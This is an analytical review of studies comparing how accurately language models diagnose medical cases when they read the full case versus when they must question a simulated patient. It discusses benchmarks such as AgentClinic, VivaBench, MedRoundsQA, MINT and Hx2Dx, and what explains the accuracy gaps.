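On MedQA, GPT-4 scored about twice as high as Llama 2 70B-chat, but in AgentClinic it scored more than 11 times as high. Guessing from the options had raised Llama 2's MedQA score. Llama 2 also had trouble with much simpler instructions than AgentClinic's. Schmidgall and colleagues report that it often ignored the request to answer with a single letter, and that it gave no usable answer to 5.9% of the questions. That share rose to 9.7% when they added one worked example to the prompt and to 13.1% when they added two. They suggest that the model's limited capacity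 for long inputs caused the increase.

An AgentClinic interview lasts up to 20 interactions and requires the doctor to request tests and announce its diagnosis in a set format. A model that loses track of a long prompt could fail to do this regardless of its medical knowledge. The scoring would also penalize that failure more in an interview, because Schmidgall and colleagues left unusable answers out of their accuracy figures, while an interview without a diagnosis counts as an error. Llama 2's 4.5% may therefore reflect an old model's handling of long instructions as much as its choice of questions.

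Results with added tools also suggest that low scores aren't due only to missing medical knowledge. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues gave the doctor a notebook whose notes it could edit and carry over from one case to the next. Llama 3 improved by up to 92% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 20% to about 38%. The notes might have contained better interviewing habits or lessons about how this particular simulation works, and only the interviewing habits would be likely to help with real patients.

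### What clinicians thought of the dialogues

Clinicians read a sample of the dialogues and rated how realistic each agent was and how much empathy the doctor agent showed. They gave moderate ratings and pointed out faults in all the speaking roles. The patient could be wordy and repeat the doctor's question back. The measurement agent sometimes returned only part of a test the doctor had ordered. The doctor sometimes made basic errors, fixed on one diagnosis or failed to investigate thoroughly, and it tended to ask about symptoms without a welcoming opening.

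The complaints about the doctor fit the idea that models question patients badly and commit to a diagnosis too soon. The complaint about the measurement agent suggests a flaw in the simulation instead. If the doctor orders the right blood test and the measurement agent returns only half of the values, the simulation is responsible for the missing facts, but a resulting wrong diagnosis still lowers the doctor's accuracy score.

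### Later scores

The 2026 version of AgentClinic covers 11 models, nine medical specialties and seven languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still leads in most settings, and the human physicians tested performed about as well as it did. That model dates from 2024, so the journal's publication date makes the results look more current than they are.

Manus and OpenManus are agents, a newer kind of system that plans its own work and uses tools such as web browsing and code. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports accuracies of up to 60.3% on AgentClinic's MedQA cases, 28.0% on the MIMIC-IV cases and 29.2% on the NEJM cases. Manus is proprietary, while OpenManus is open-source and, in this test, ran on Meta's Llama 4 with additional medical agents. The two systems were only modestly more accurate than ordinary language models, although they used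 more than ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took more than twice as long.

The small gains make sense if missing case facts were a large part of the problem. The doctor can learn from a web search that jaw pain suggests arteritis, but can learn only from the patient whether her jaw hurts. The gains would also be small if the original models already knew enough medicine but misinterpreted what they had found, so the result doesn't identify the cause.

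The highest of the later scores comes from *SOTA Agentic medical interaction benchmarks and papers with code* on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. It lists OpenAI's o3 at 65.8% on the MedQA cases and 50.6% on a MIMIC-IV set, but doesn't describe how the tests were run. The listed MedQA score is less than 4 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2024 score, and a different patient model or grader could easily produce a difference of that size.

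*Medmarks* has since run AgentClinic on newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, again with 20 turns. GPT-5.2 ranked first across the suite's open-ended tasks, but that ranking combines AgentClinic with tests that involve no interview.

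## Do newer models still lose accuracy?

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested newer models on the same cases in two formats, reading the full case and questioning a patient. In all 25 comparisons of a model's two scores, the conversation score was lower, by 11 to 44 percentage points. The size of the drop depends heavily on how each study ran its conversations. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

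### Keeping the answer options

JAMA Clinical Challenges are puzzle cases that the medical journal *JAMA* publishes with a multiple-choice question. *Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* (2025) turned 815 of them into conversations. One language model played the patient, and another supplied examination findings, laboratory results and imaging when the tested model asked for them. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points.

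| Model | Vignette, with options | Conversation, with options | Gap | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.8 | 69.1 | 10.7 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 51.3 | 23.2 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.9 | 49.7 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distill | 69.0 | 34.0 | 35.0 | 9.3 |

OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It lost less than half as much accuracy as GPT-4o did and generally took fewer turns. It may have asked better questions or made better use of the answers.

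Reasoning training doesn't always help, though. The DeepSeek model in the table is a Llama 3 model of the same size as the one above it, retrained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The two scored within 2 points of each other on the vignettes, but the retrained model scored almost 16 points lower in conversation. The retraining may have made it worse at back-and-forth exchanges, or the retrained model may have broken the rules of the simulation more often.

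In conversation, o1's accuracy fell another 37 points when the answer options were removed. Its total fall from 79.8% to 31.7% therefore combines the effects of switching to conversation and removing the options, as does AgentClinic's headline figure. Separating the two effects also requires free-response scores on the vignettes. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* (Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with some of the same researchers, provides these for GPT-4o on 218 text-only neurosurgery questions. Without options, the model got 78.4% right from the vignettes. It got 30.3% right when it could only talk to the patient, and 61.8% when it could also request examination findings and test results.

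With access to those results, the free-response gap shrank from 48.1 points to 16.6. Some of the improvement may have come from the patient's instructions, which Sangwon and colleagues also rewrote. But the tests probably matter a great deal in neurosurgery, where a scan often shows what the patient can't describe.

With options, the gap shrank much less, from 28.1 points to 21.6. The options may have led GPT-4o to end the interview sooner. When it had access to tests, its conversations averaged 18 messages with options and 23 without. CRAFT-MD avoided this by showing the options only after the interview.

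### Stopping after a few requests

VivaBench, the oral-exam simulation by Chiu and colleagues, never shows answer options. Its 990 cases come from published case reports, and physicians reviewed each one. The model first interviews and examines the patient and gives a provisional diagnosis. It then orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. It can't return to the patient after ordering a test, so if the woman with the headache had a high sedimentation rate, the model could no longer ask about her jaw after seeing the result.

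The researchers scored six models on the 934 cases that all of them completed. Each model could list up to five diagnoses, but the main measure, exact top-1 accuracy, counts only the first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 69% when it read the full case and 35% when it had to question the patient. The other five models lost 26 to 44 points. Gemini's accuracy still fell from 86% to 48% when any of its five diagnoses could count, so ranking the right disease too low doesn't explain its loss.

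The models requested very little information. They could take 20 steps per case, with at most 10 requests for history, 5 for examinations, 3 for imaging and 3 for laboratory tests. On average, Gemini made 6.7 requests and DeepSeek-R1 only 3.5. But more requests didn't guarantee a better result. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick made 6.5 and scored 23%, the same as DeepSeek-R1.

Chiu and colleagues therefore also measured what the models asked for. Experts had marked the facts in each case that bear on the diagnosis, which gives two measures:

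$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant facts requested}}{\text{all facts requested}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant facts requested}}{\text{all relevant facts}}$$

Suppose the relevant facts about the woman with the headache are her jaw pain, her sore scalp, the tender artery and the sedimentation rate. A model that asks about her jaw, her scalp and her sleep has a precision of 2/3, because two of its three requests were relevant. Its recall is 2/4, because it found two of the four relevant facts and missed the artery and the sedimentation rate. Recall is a form of evidence coverage that counts only relevant facts.

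Most of the models had higher precision than recall, so they asked relevant questions but too few of them. They were worse at choosing tests than at choosing what to ask the patient. Many of the tests they ordered were routine blood tests that the case report didn't mention, and some were obscure genetic tests. The routine tests count against precision even if a careful doctor would have ordered them.

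The researchers also calculated both measures using only the facts relevant to the diagnoses that the model proposed. These versions measure how well a model investigates its own hypotheses, which may all be wrong. For example, a model that considered only tension headache could do well without asking about the jaw.

A language model sorted the failures by cause, attributing 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to closing the case too early, 90 to inadequate tests and 9 to coding errors. In one case that was closed too early, a 28-year-old man had severe upper abdominal pain. The tested model correctly suspected pancreatitis, confirmed it with blood tests and stopped with full confidence. It never looked for the cause, a duodenal ulcer that had led to a blockage.

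The 34-point gap for Gemini is probably inflated, because the two formats were graded differently. In conversation, a correct diagnosis counted only if the model had also ordered at least one relevant test, so a model that diagnosed arteritis from the jaw pain alone would get no credit. This rule may be good medical practice, but it lowers only the conversational score, because models reading the full case didn't have to order anything.

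The exact measure also requires a close match to the reference diagnosis or its code in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. A looser measure accepts related codes, similar wording and alternative diagnoses that the reviewers approved. On that measure, Gemini scored 93% from the full case and 75% after its own inquiry. The gap falls to 18 points, even though the rule about tests still applies. So in many conversations, Gemini came close to the right diagnosis but didn't identify it exactly.

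### How a model that asks little can score best

In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,387 cases, this time grading both formats the same way. They sorted the facts of each case into a record with 24 slots, such as the main symptom, its duration, past illnesses and smoking. The models diagnosed each case once from the complete record and once by questioning a simulated patient who held the same record. The models never saw answer options. GPT-4o graded every diagnosis, and on a sample of 200 dialogues its grades matched the majority of three physicians about 88% to 90% of the time.

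The table shows eight of the models. Slot coverage is the average share of a case's filled slots that the model's questions brought out.

| Model | Complete record (%) | Conversation (%) | Gap (points) | Slot coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 14.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 60.3 | 36.4 | 23.9 | 11.6 |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6 | 35.8 | 24.8 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5 | 31.6 | 35.9 | 10.2 |
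| GLM-5 | 64.7 | 31.2 | 33.5 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8 | 26.7 | 39.1 | 25.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2 | 19.8 | 13.4 | 24.0 |

Of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the most accuracy in conversation and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, lost the least. Phi-4 had little to lose, since it got only a third of the cases right from the complete record. It kept 60% of that accuracy, about the same share as Kimi-K2.5, the best model.

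The three models with the lowest slot coverage ranked first, second and fourth in conversation. This doesn't necessarily mean that asking less is better, because slot coverage leaves out much of the information the models had. Their instructions already included a short chart of examination and test findings, which they were supposed to treat as if they had just obtained them. A finding in the chart counts toward slot coverage only if the model also asks about it.

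One case is a 55-year-old smoker with emphysema, a lung disease, whose chart describes wheezing and an X-ray showing overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm. A model could probably name the disease from this without asking anything, and its slot coverage would then be zero. Slot coverage also counts every slot equally, so asking how much the patient weighs counts as much as asking about the main symptom. Kimi-K2.5 may have asked a few valuable questions, or it may have relied on the chart and its medical knowledge, which seems to have been the best of the group.

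The models' losses of 13 to 39 points are also harder to explain because the chart gave them the test results from the start. In one case, the chart of a confused 63-year-old man showed a blood sodium of 110, far below the normal range of roughly 135 to 145. He had a hormone disorder that makes the body retain water. The model kept asking general questions about his symptoms and habits for all 20 turns and never gave a diagnosis.

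Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 conversations in which three of the models failed to reach the correct diagnosis. In 40% of them, the model hedged or suggested further tests even when it had enough evidence. In 30%, it never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive. It gave too broad a diagnosis in 13% and no usable one in 9%. The reviewers therefore didn't identify missed questions as a fault in most of the conversations. To learn which faults arose from having to question the patient, the researchers would also have to classify in the same way the errors that models made from the complete records.

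Allowing more turns probably wouldn't have helped much. Most models usually stopped before the 20-turn limit, and accuracy leveled off after 6 to 12 turns. Only HuatuoGPT, a small medical model, gained much from longer conversations.

### Why the gaps don't form a trend

The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect the gap:

| | JAMA Clinical Challenges | VivaBench (Chiu and colleagues) | MedRoundsQA (Mohamed and colleagues) |
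|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 815 | 934 scored | 1,387 |
| Answer options | Yes, in both formats | No, in both formats | No, in both formats |
| Tests in conversation | On request | On request, after the interview ends | Results in the instructions from the start |
| Turn budget | Not given in the abstract | 20 steps, with limits for each type of request | 20 turns |
| Grading | Match with the correct option | Disease name or code; in conversation, also a relevant test | GPT-4o, same rules in both formats |
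| Best model in conversation | o1: 79.8% to 69.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 69% to 35% | Kimi-K2.5: 72.0% to 41.9% |
| Gap for that model | 10.7 points | 34 points | 30.1 points |
| Range of gaps | 10.7 to 35.0 | 26 to 44 | 13.4 to 39.1 |

In order of publication, the gap was 19.3 points for GPT-4, as measured by Johri and colleagues, then 10.7, 34 and 30.1 points for the best model in each later study. A difference of 20 points between two studies can arise without any difference between the models. On the same 218 neurosurgery questions, GPT-4o alone had gaps ranging from 16.6 to 48.1 points, depending on the answer format and its access to tests.

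Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. With a limit of 12 turns, Kimi-K2.5 correctly diagnosed 54% of MedRoundsQA's easy cases and 18% of its hard ones. Accuracy shifted by 7 to 8 points when Mohamed and colleagues changed the patient's level of education, and so the way the patient spoke, but kept the facts the same. A study's publication date is also a poor guide to the age of its models, since the 2026 study includes GPT-4o, from 2024.

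Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. In MedRoundsQA, the gap between accuracy with the full case and accuracy in conversation was 2 to 12 points smaller for three models from 2026 (Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5) than for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, had a larger gap than GPT-4o and scored lower in conversation. Newer models seem to lose somewhat less accuracy on average, but the improvement is neither large nor consistent.

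### The strongest models of 2026

No published study reports a conversation gap for the strongest models of late 2026. The most capable models tested both on questioning a patient and on reading the full case are leading ones from 2024 and 2025, such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and open-weight models from early 2026, such as Kimi-K2.5. Ravenda and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT Luna 6 and fast, cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and found accuracy losses of 24.8 to 36.5 points.

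*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models, including the strongest, in conversation on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model had 32 turns in total to question a simulated patient and use software tools to look up records and order tests. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly, and GPT-6 Astra diagnosed 87.4%. GPT-4o scored 66.4% on the same cases, so accuracy in conversation has clearly improved.

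Accuracy on complete cases can't exceed 100%, so these scores mean that the two Claude models could lose at most 9.3 points on these cases and GPT-6 Astra at most 12.6. Losses could be larger on harder cases.

A model could diagnose a case correctly without doing everything the clinicians wanted. For each case, they had listed the topics to ask about and the tools to use. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the topics on average, but it used all the required tools in only 44.1% of cases. It met every requirement, including the correct diagnosis, in 29.4% of cases, the highest share of any model.

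Fang and colleagues also compared conversation with a single-turn version for five models. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation, GPT-5.4 mini 8.7 points better and GPT-4o mini 2.4 points better. However, the models could obtain test results in conversation, while the single-turn version gave only the complaint, history, medications and similar background. These three models may therefore still lose accuracy by having to question the patient, but what they gained from the encounter outweighed that loss.

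Two DeepSeek models were much less accurate in conversation. V4 Pro's accuracy fell by 34.5 points and V4 Flash's by 46.2. V4 Pro covered more of the topics that the clinicians wanted raised than GPT-5.4 did (87.8% against 73.5%) but diagnosed far fewer cases correctly (29.4% against 80.2%), so poor history-taking probably doesn't explain its loss. V4 Pro used all the required tools in only 13.8% of the cases, so it may have missed important test results or had trouble operating the software.

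## Does accuracy fall merely because facts arrive in pieces?

A model that questions a patient must both ask for the facts and combine them across many turns. To measure the effect of scattering alone, researchers give the model every fact in a case, one piece at a time, whether or not it asks. On multiple-choice exam cases, the strongest models tested this way lost 0.5 to 3 points of accuracy, and weaker ones lost up to 11. The losses are much larger if the model's first answer is the one scored, because most models answer before they have seen the whole case.

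### The same case, cut into pieces

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MINT (the Medical Incremental N-Turn Benchmark), a test built from 1,035 exam-style cases. Of these, 600 are MedQA cases that CRAFT-MD also used, and 199 are CRAFT-MD's skin cases. The rest come from two other question collections, MedMCQA and MedBullets. A language model cut each case into about nine pieces on average, labeled each piece with one of 13 categories, such as family history or laboratory results, and then reworded it as a full sentence. The headache case might begin "The patient is a 72-year-old woman", and the sedimentation rate would come several turns later.

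Eleven models diagnosed the cases in four conditions:

- **Original text:** the whole case and the question in one message.
- **Joined pieces:** the reworded pieces, put back together in one message.
- **Question first:** the question and answer options, then one piece per turn. After each piece, the model could wait, answer or change its answer.
- **Question last:** one piece per turn, then the question and options at the end.

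Accuracy on the joined pieces shows whether the rewording lost any information. The question-last condition differs only in spreading the pieces over turns, since the model has no question to answer until it has every fact. The table gives accuracy on the MedQA cases in percent, and the drop from original text to question last in percentage points.

| Model | Original text | Joined pieces | Question last | Loss |
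|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| o4-mini | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 91.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 4.0 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 2.7 |
| Med42-v2-8B | 72.5 | 70.5 | 62.5 | 10.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.9 | 68.5 | 57.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 65.2 | 58.9 | 4.9 |
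| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 3.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.5 | 44.8 | 39.0 | 7.5 |

For GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, the loss amounts to about three cases in 600. The weaker models generally lost more, though not in strict order of ability. Three of the four Med42 and MedGemma models lost more than 7 points, even though they are built for medicine.

The reported losses may slightly understate the true ones for the best models, because the accuracy figures leave out cases in which a model never answered. These were 2.0% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.5% for GPT-5-mini. Counting them as errors would raise the loss to about 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2 points for GPT-5-mini.

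Even so, scattered facts can't account for much of a 20- or 30-point gap between full-case and conversational accuracy in a strong model that chooses from options. They may have mattered more for older models. GPT-4's accuracy on CRAFT-MD's vignettes was closer to Med42-v2-70B's than to GPT-5-mini's, and summarizing its conversations recovered about 4 points when it had answer options. A loss of several points from scattering would fit both results.

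Splitting a case into more pieces doesn't seem to lower accuracy either. When Fang, Chen and colleagues divided the MedQA cases into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns and put the question last, accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 96.5%, with no steady decline.

### Answering before the facts are in

The question-first condition measures whether models commit to an answer too early. Most answered well before the end, although their instructions were to wait if they had too little information. On the MedQA cases, 76.5% of GPT-5-mini's first answers were correct, compared with 94.8% of its final answers. It changed a wrong answer to the right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%, which accounts for the full 18.3-point rise.

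The table shows six of the models. The average turn of the first answer is based on cases with nine turns, and the other columns show percentages for MedQA.

| Model | Turn of first answer | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | No final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 4.1 | 76.3 | 93.6 | 18.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
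| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.1 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 30.9 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 7.2 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 50.3 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 1.0 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 34.2 | 4.3 | 0.0 |

The study's headline figure, that models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns, comes from GPT-5-mini alone, in the test with 4 to 16 turns. In nine-turn cases the same model answered at turn 3.7 on average, so much of the headline figure probably comes from the shortest conversations, where two turns are half the total.

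Med42-v2-70B answered far earlier. In 99.9% of cases it chose an answer as soon as it saw the question and options, before receiving any facts about the patient. It then received every fact and could change its answer, yet its final accuracy was 10.7 points lower than when the question came last. For GPT-5-mini, the difference was only 0.2 points. A weaker model can therefore keep an early guess that a stronger model would drop once the facts contradicted it.

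A strong model can still lose accuracy if its first answer ends the encounter, as a diagnosis does in most conversational tests. For those tests, GPT-5-mini's 76.5% is a better guide than its 94.8%, though it is probably too low. Answering early carried no penalty in MINT, because facts kept arriving after the model answered and the instructions let it change its answer. A model might wait longer if it knew that its answer was final.

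A model can also wait too long to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no final answer in 21.7% of the MedQA cases, even after seeing every fact. The general instructions didn't say how many turns to expect, so it may have been waiting for more. Its final accuracy was 93.2% on the cases it answered, but would be about 73% if missing answers counted as errors, as missing diagnoses do in AgentClinic.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examined cases in which a model had given a wrong diagnosis too soon. The researchers supplied the evidence up to the point that annotators had marked as sufficient. Across nine models, the model then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, so waiting could have prevented about half to three-quarters of the errors. In the rest, the model still ranked a wrong disease first despite having enough evidence.

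Models may sometimes answer early because the exam format calls for an answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions. Five leading models still chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. Instructions that stressed safety lowered this rate, but not to zero.

### Do laboratory results tempt models to answer?

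Fang, Chen and colleagues also moved the laboratory results to turn 2, 5 or 10 of ten-turn cases. When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on that turn in 75.0% of cases. The share fell to 13.9% when they came at turn 5 and 8.3% when they came at turn 10. At turn 2, the share was higher for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests (88.0%) than for others (45.5%).

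These percentages match 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36, so the sample was apparently small. The two later figures were also bound to be lower because GPT-5-mini had often answered before the results arrived. So the evidence that laboratory results prompt an answer comes mostly from cases where they appeared at turn 2.

An early answer of this kind isn't necessarily bad. A sedimentation rate of 92 in a 72-year-old with a new headache is a good reason to think of arteritis. In the wider set of 249 MedQA cases with laboratory findings, moving the results changed when GPT-5-mini first answered but hardly changed how often it was right. Its first answers were 76.8% correct when the results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late.

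The study's abstract nevertheless states that placing such evidence later prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. That number instead matches the effect of moving the question. With the laboratory results late in both cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 69.1% on its first answers when the question came first and 92.4% when it came last.

### Why other tasks show much larger losses

Outside medicine, spreading a task over several messages can lower accuracy far more. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. On average, the models scored 39% lower, in relative terms, than when they received the whole task in one message. They kept 95.1% of their single-message score when the reworded pieces were joined in one message, so the rewording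 explains little of the loss.

For example, in one of the arithmetic problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model that knows only his speed and his target may answer three hours. A later message mentions the melting, which makes the correct answer five hours. Laban and colleagues found that models often give a full solution too early, fill in the missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answer. The models also neglect facts from the middle of the conversation.

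Repeated runs support this account. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and found that when the facts arrived in pieces, the score in the best runs fell by only 16% on average, while the spread between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could still solve most of the tasks, but their success depended much more on how each conversation went.

An extra experiment separates the effect of missing facts from that of the earlier conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it saw the joined pieces alone and 59.1% when they were spread over turns. Its score rose to 76.6% when the researchers added a last message that restated every piece. In the conference version, Laban and colleagues (2026) add that this message also told the model its earlier answers were wrong. The model still scored 14 points lower than with the joined pieces alone, even though it now had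 all the facts in one message, so the remaining loss must come from what came earlier in the conversation, most likely the model's own attempts.

Later studies confirm that the problem persists, although its size varies:

- The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in early 2026. The average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.
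- *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a loss of at least 31%, mainly on arithmetic problems, and then recovered 75% to 100% of it by training the models. The loss is therefore not a fixed limit of language models.
- Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on factual questions with short answers, which resemble naming a disease more than writing code does. The models lost 17% when they answered from memory and 11.7% when they could look up documents. Rewording alone cost the largest models almost 6%.

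Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models on four of Laban's tasks and found that average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. Two of the newest models show how much this depends on the task (accuracy in percent):

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, spread out | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
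| Code | 96.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Arithmetic | 95.2 | 76.7 | 95.2 | 65.0 |
| Software commands | 86.5 | 41.3 | 95.2 | 51.0 |
| Database queries | 94.4 | 43.0 | 94.4 | 42.1 |

On the database tasks, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% when the task was given in pieces. These scores are suspiciously close for models of quite different strength, which suggests that something in the tasks or the scoring limited all five.

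Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user propose a change and then withdraw it, which lowered accuracy by another 8.1 points. Accuracy might fall similarly when a patient says her headache began last week, then corrects herself and says it began three weeks ago. MINT's cases contain no such corrections.

Differences between the tasks may explain why GPT-5-mini lost 0.5 points in MINT while models lose a third of their score on Laban's tasks. Laban and colleagues suspect that the loss is greatest when a model must produce its own answer and each new piece of information changes the whole solution. MINT's models only chose from a list. They also had no chance to make a wrong attempt when the question came last, because until then they replied with little more than "wait".

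Unlike MINT, a real interview usually requires the model to name the disease without answer options, and the conversation includes the model's own questions, which may reflect a wrong early guess. MINT's question-last result may therefore underestimate how much accuracy falls when facts are scattered through an interview. A free-response version of MINT would show how much of the difference comes from the options.

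### Weak early lists, strong final diagnoses

Doctors use an early differential diagnosis to decide what to ask and test. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, using 29 teaching cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. The models received the facts of each case in stages and had to give, in turn, a differential diagnosis, suitable tests, a final diagnosis and treatment.

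The models did worst on the differential diagnosis. According to HealthDay (2026), every model failed more than 80% of those questions but fewer than 40% of the questions about the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

The scoring exaggerates the contrast. Questions asked for all the answers that apply, and a response failed unless it included every correct option and no wrong ones. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 90% of the time, independently, it will get the whole list right only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). A final diagnosis normally has fewer correct answers. When Rao and colleagues analyzed accuracy instead of complete failures, differential diagnosis scored about 21 points below final diagnosis, a much smaller but still clear weakness. Mass General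 Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, says that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information.

The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so the models may do better in normal use. They didn't test clinicians, who might also fail many of these strictly graded lists.

A poor early list of diagnoses did little harm in this study, because the model received the next facts regardless of what it had listed. In an interview, a model that leaves arteritis off its list may never order the blood test that points to it. None of the experiments that supplied the facts can measure this harm, because their models never had to get facts from a patient.

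## Does a better interviewer's transcript restore the lost accuracy?

A better interview restores some of the lost accuracy, but how much depends on the model. Ravenda and colleagues asked six models to diagnose patients from interviews that a seventh, GLM 5.3 Flash, had conducted. The three weakest models recovered 65% to 71% of the accuracy they had lost, while the three stronger ones recovered only 15% to 38%. Poor interviews therefore seem to explain much of the weak models' loss. The cause of the stronger models' remaining loss is less clear, since even GLM, the best interviewer in the study, did far worse in conversation than with the full case.

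### Seven models on the same 1,000 cases

*Hx2Dx* uses 1,000 case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between September 1992 and June 2026. The researchers left out patients who couldn't speak for themselves, such as those in a coma. In each interview, the model has up to 50 turns to question the scripted patient and request results from a registry of the original findings.

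Each model also diagnosed every case from a single prompt. The prompt contained the one-sentence referral, the patient's whole script and everything in the registry, including scans and other images, but not the diagnosis or the journal's discussion of it. So the model had all the evidence a perfect interviewer could have obtained. The table shows accuracy in percent and the loss in percentage points.

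| Model | Full case | Own interview | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 36.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 34.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 29.4 |

All seven losses are statistically significant. GPT-6 Luna ranked first in accuracy with the full case but third in conversation.

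These figures count partly correct diagnoses as successes. A partly correct answer names the right kind of disease or the right mechanism, but not the specific disease. Ravenda and colleagues argue that such an answer would still send the patient to the right specialist and confirmatory tests. Partly correct answers made up about 70% of the weak models' successes in conversation, compared with a third of GLM's. After its own interviews, GLM named the exact disease in 36.6% of cases, whereas the three weakest models did so in only 6% to 8%.

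Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was one of the tested models, and it also played the patient, ran the registry and graded the answers. These roles could have given it an advantage, but it still lost almost as much accuracy as GPT-6 Luna.

### Giving GLM's interviews to the other models

The researchers chose GLM's interviews because GLM had the highest accuracy in conversation. They then transferred each interview as follows:

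1. They deleted GLM's final diagnosis.
2. They rebuilt the exchange as if the receiving model had conducted it, with the same instructions and referral, GLM's questions and test orders, the patient's answers, the test results and any images.
3. They included GLM's written readings of the images, but not its internal reasoning.
4. They told the receiving model to end the encounter and give a diagnosis, which the same grader marked.

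The share of the loss that a model recovered is its gain from GLM's interviews divided by its original loss:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy with GLM's interview} - \text{accuracy with own interview}}{\text{accuracy with full case} - \text{accuracy with own interview}}$$

For Llama 4 Scout, this is (48.0 − 23.6) / (57.9 − 23.6), or 24.4 of 34.3 points, which is 71%.

| Model | Accuracy with GLM's interview (%) | Gain (points) | Share of loss recovered | Still below full case (points) |
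|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.0 | 24.4 | 71% | 9.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 45.9 | 24.0 | 70% | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.9 | 19.2 | 65% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 52.2 | 13.7 | 38% | 22.5 |
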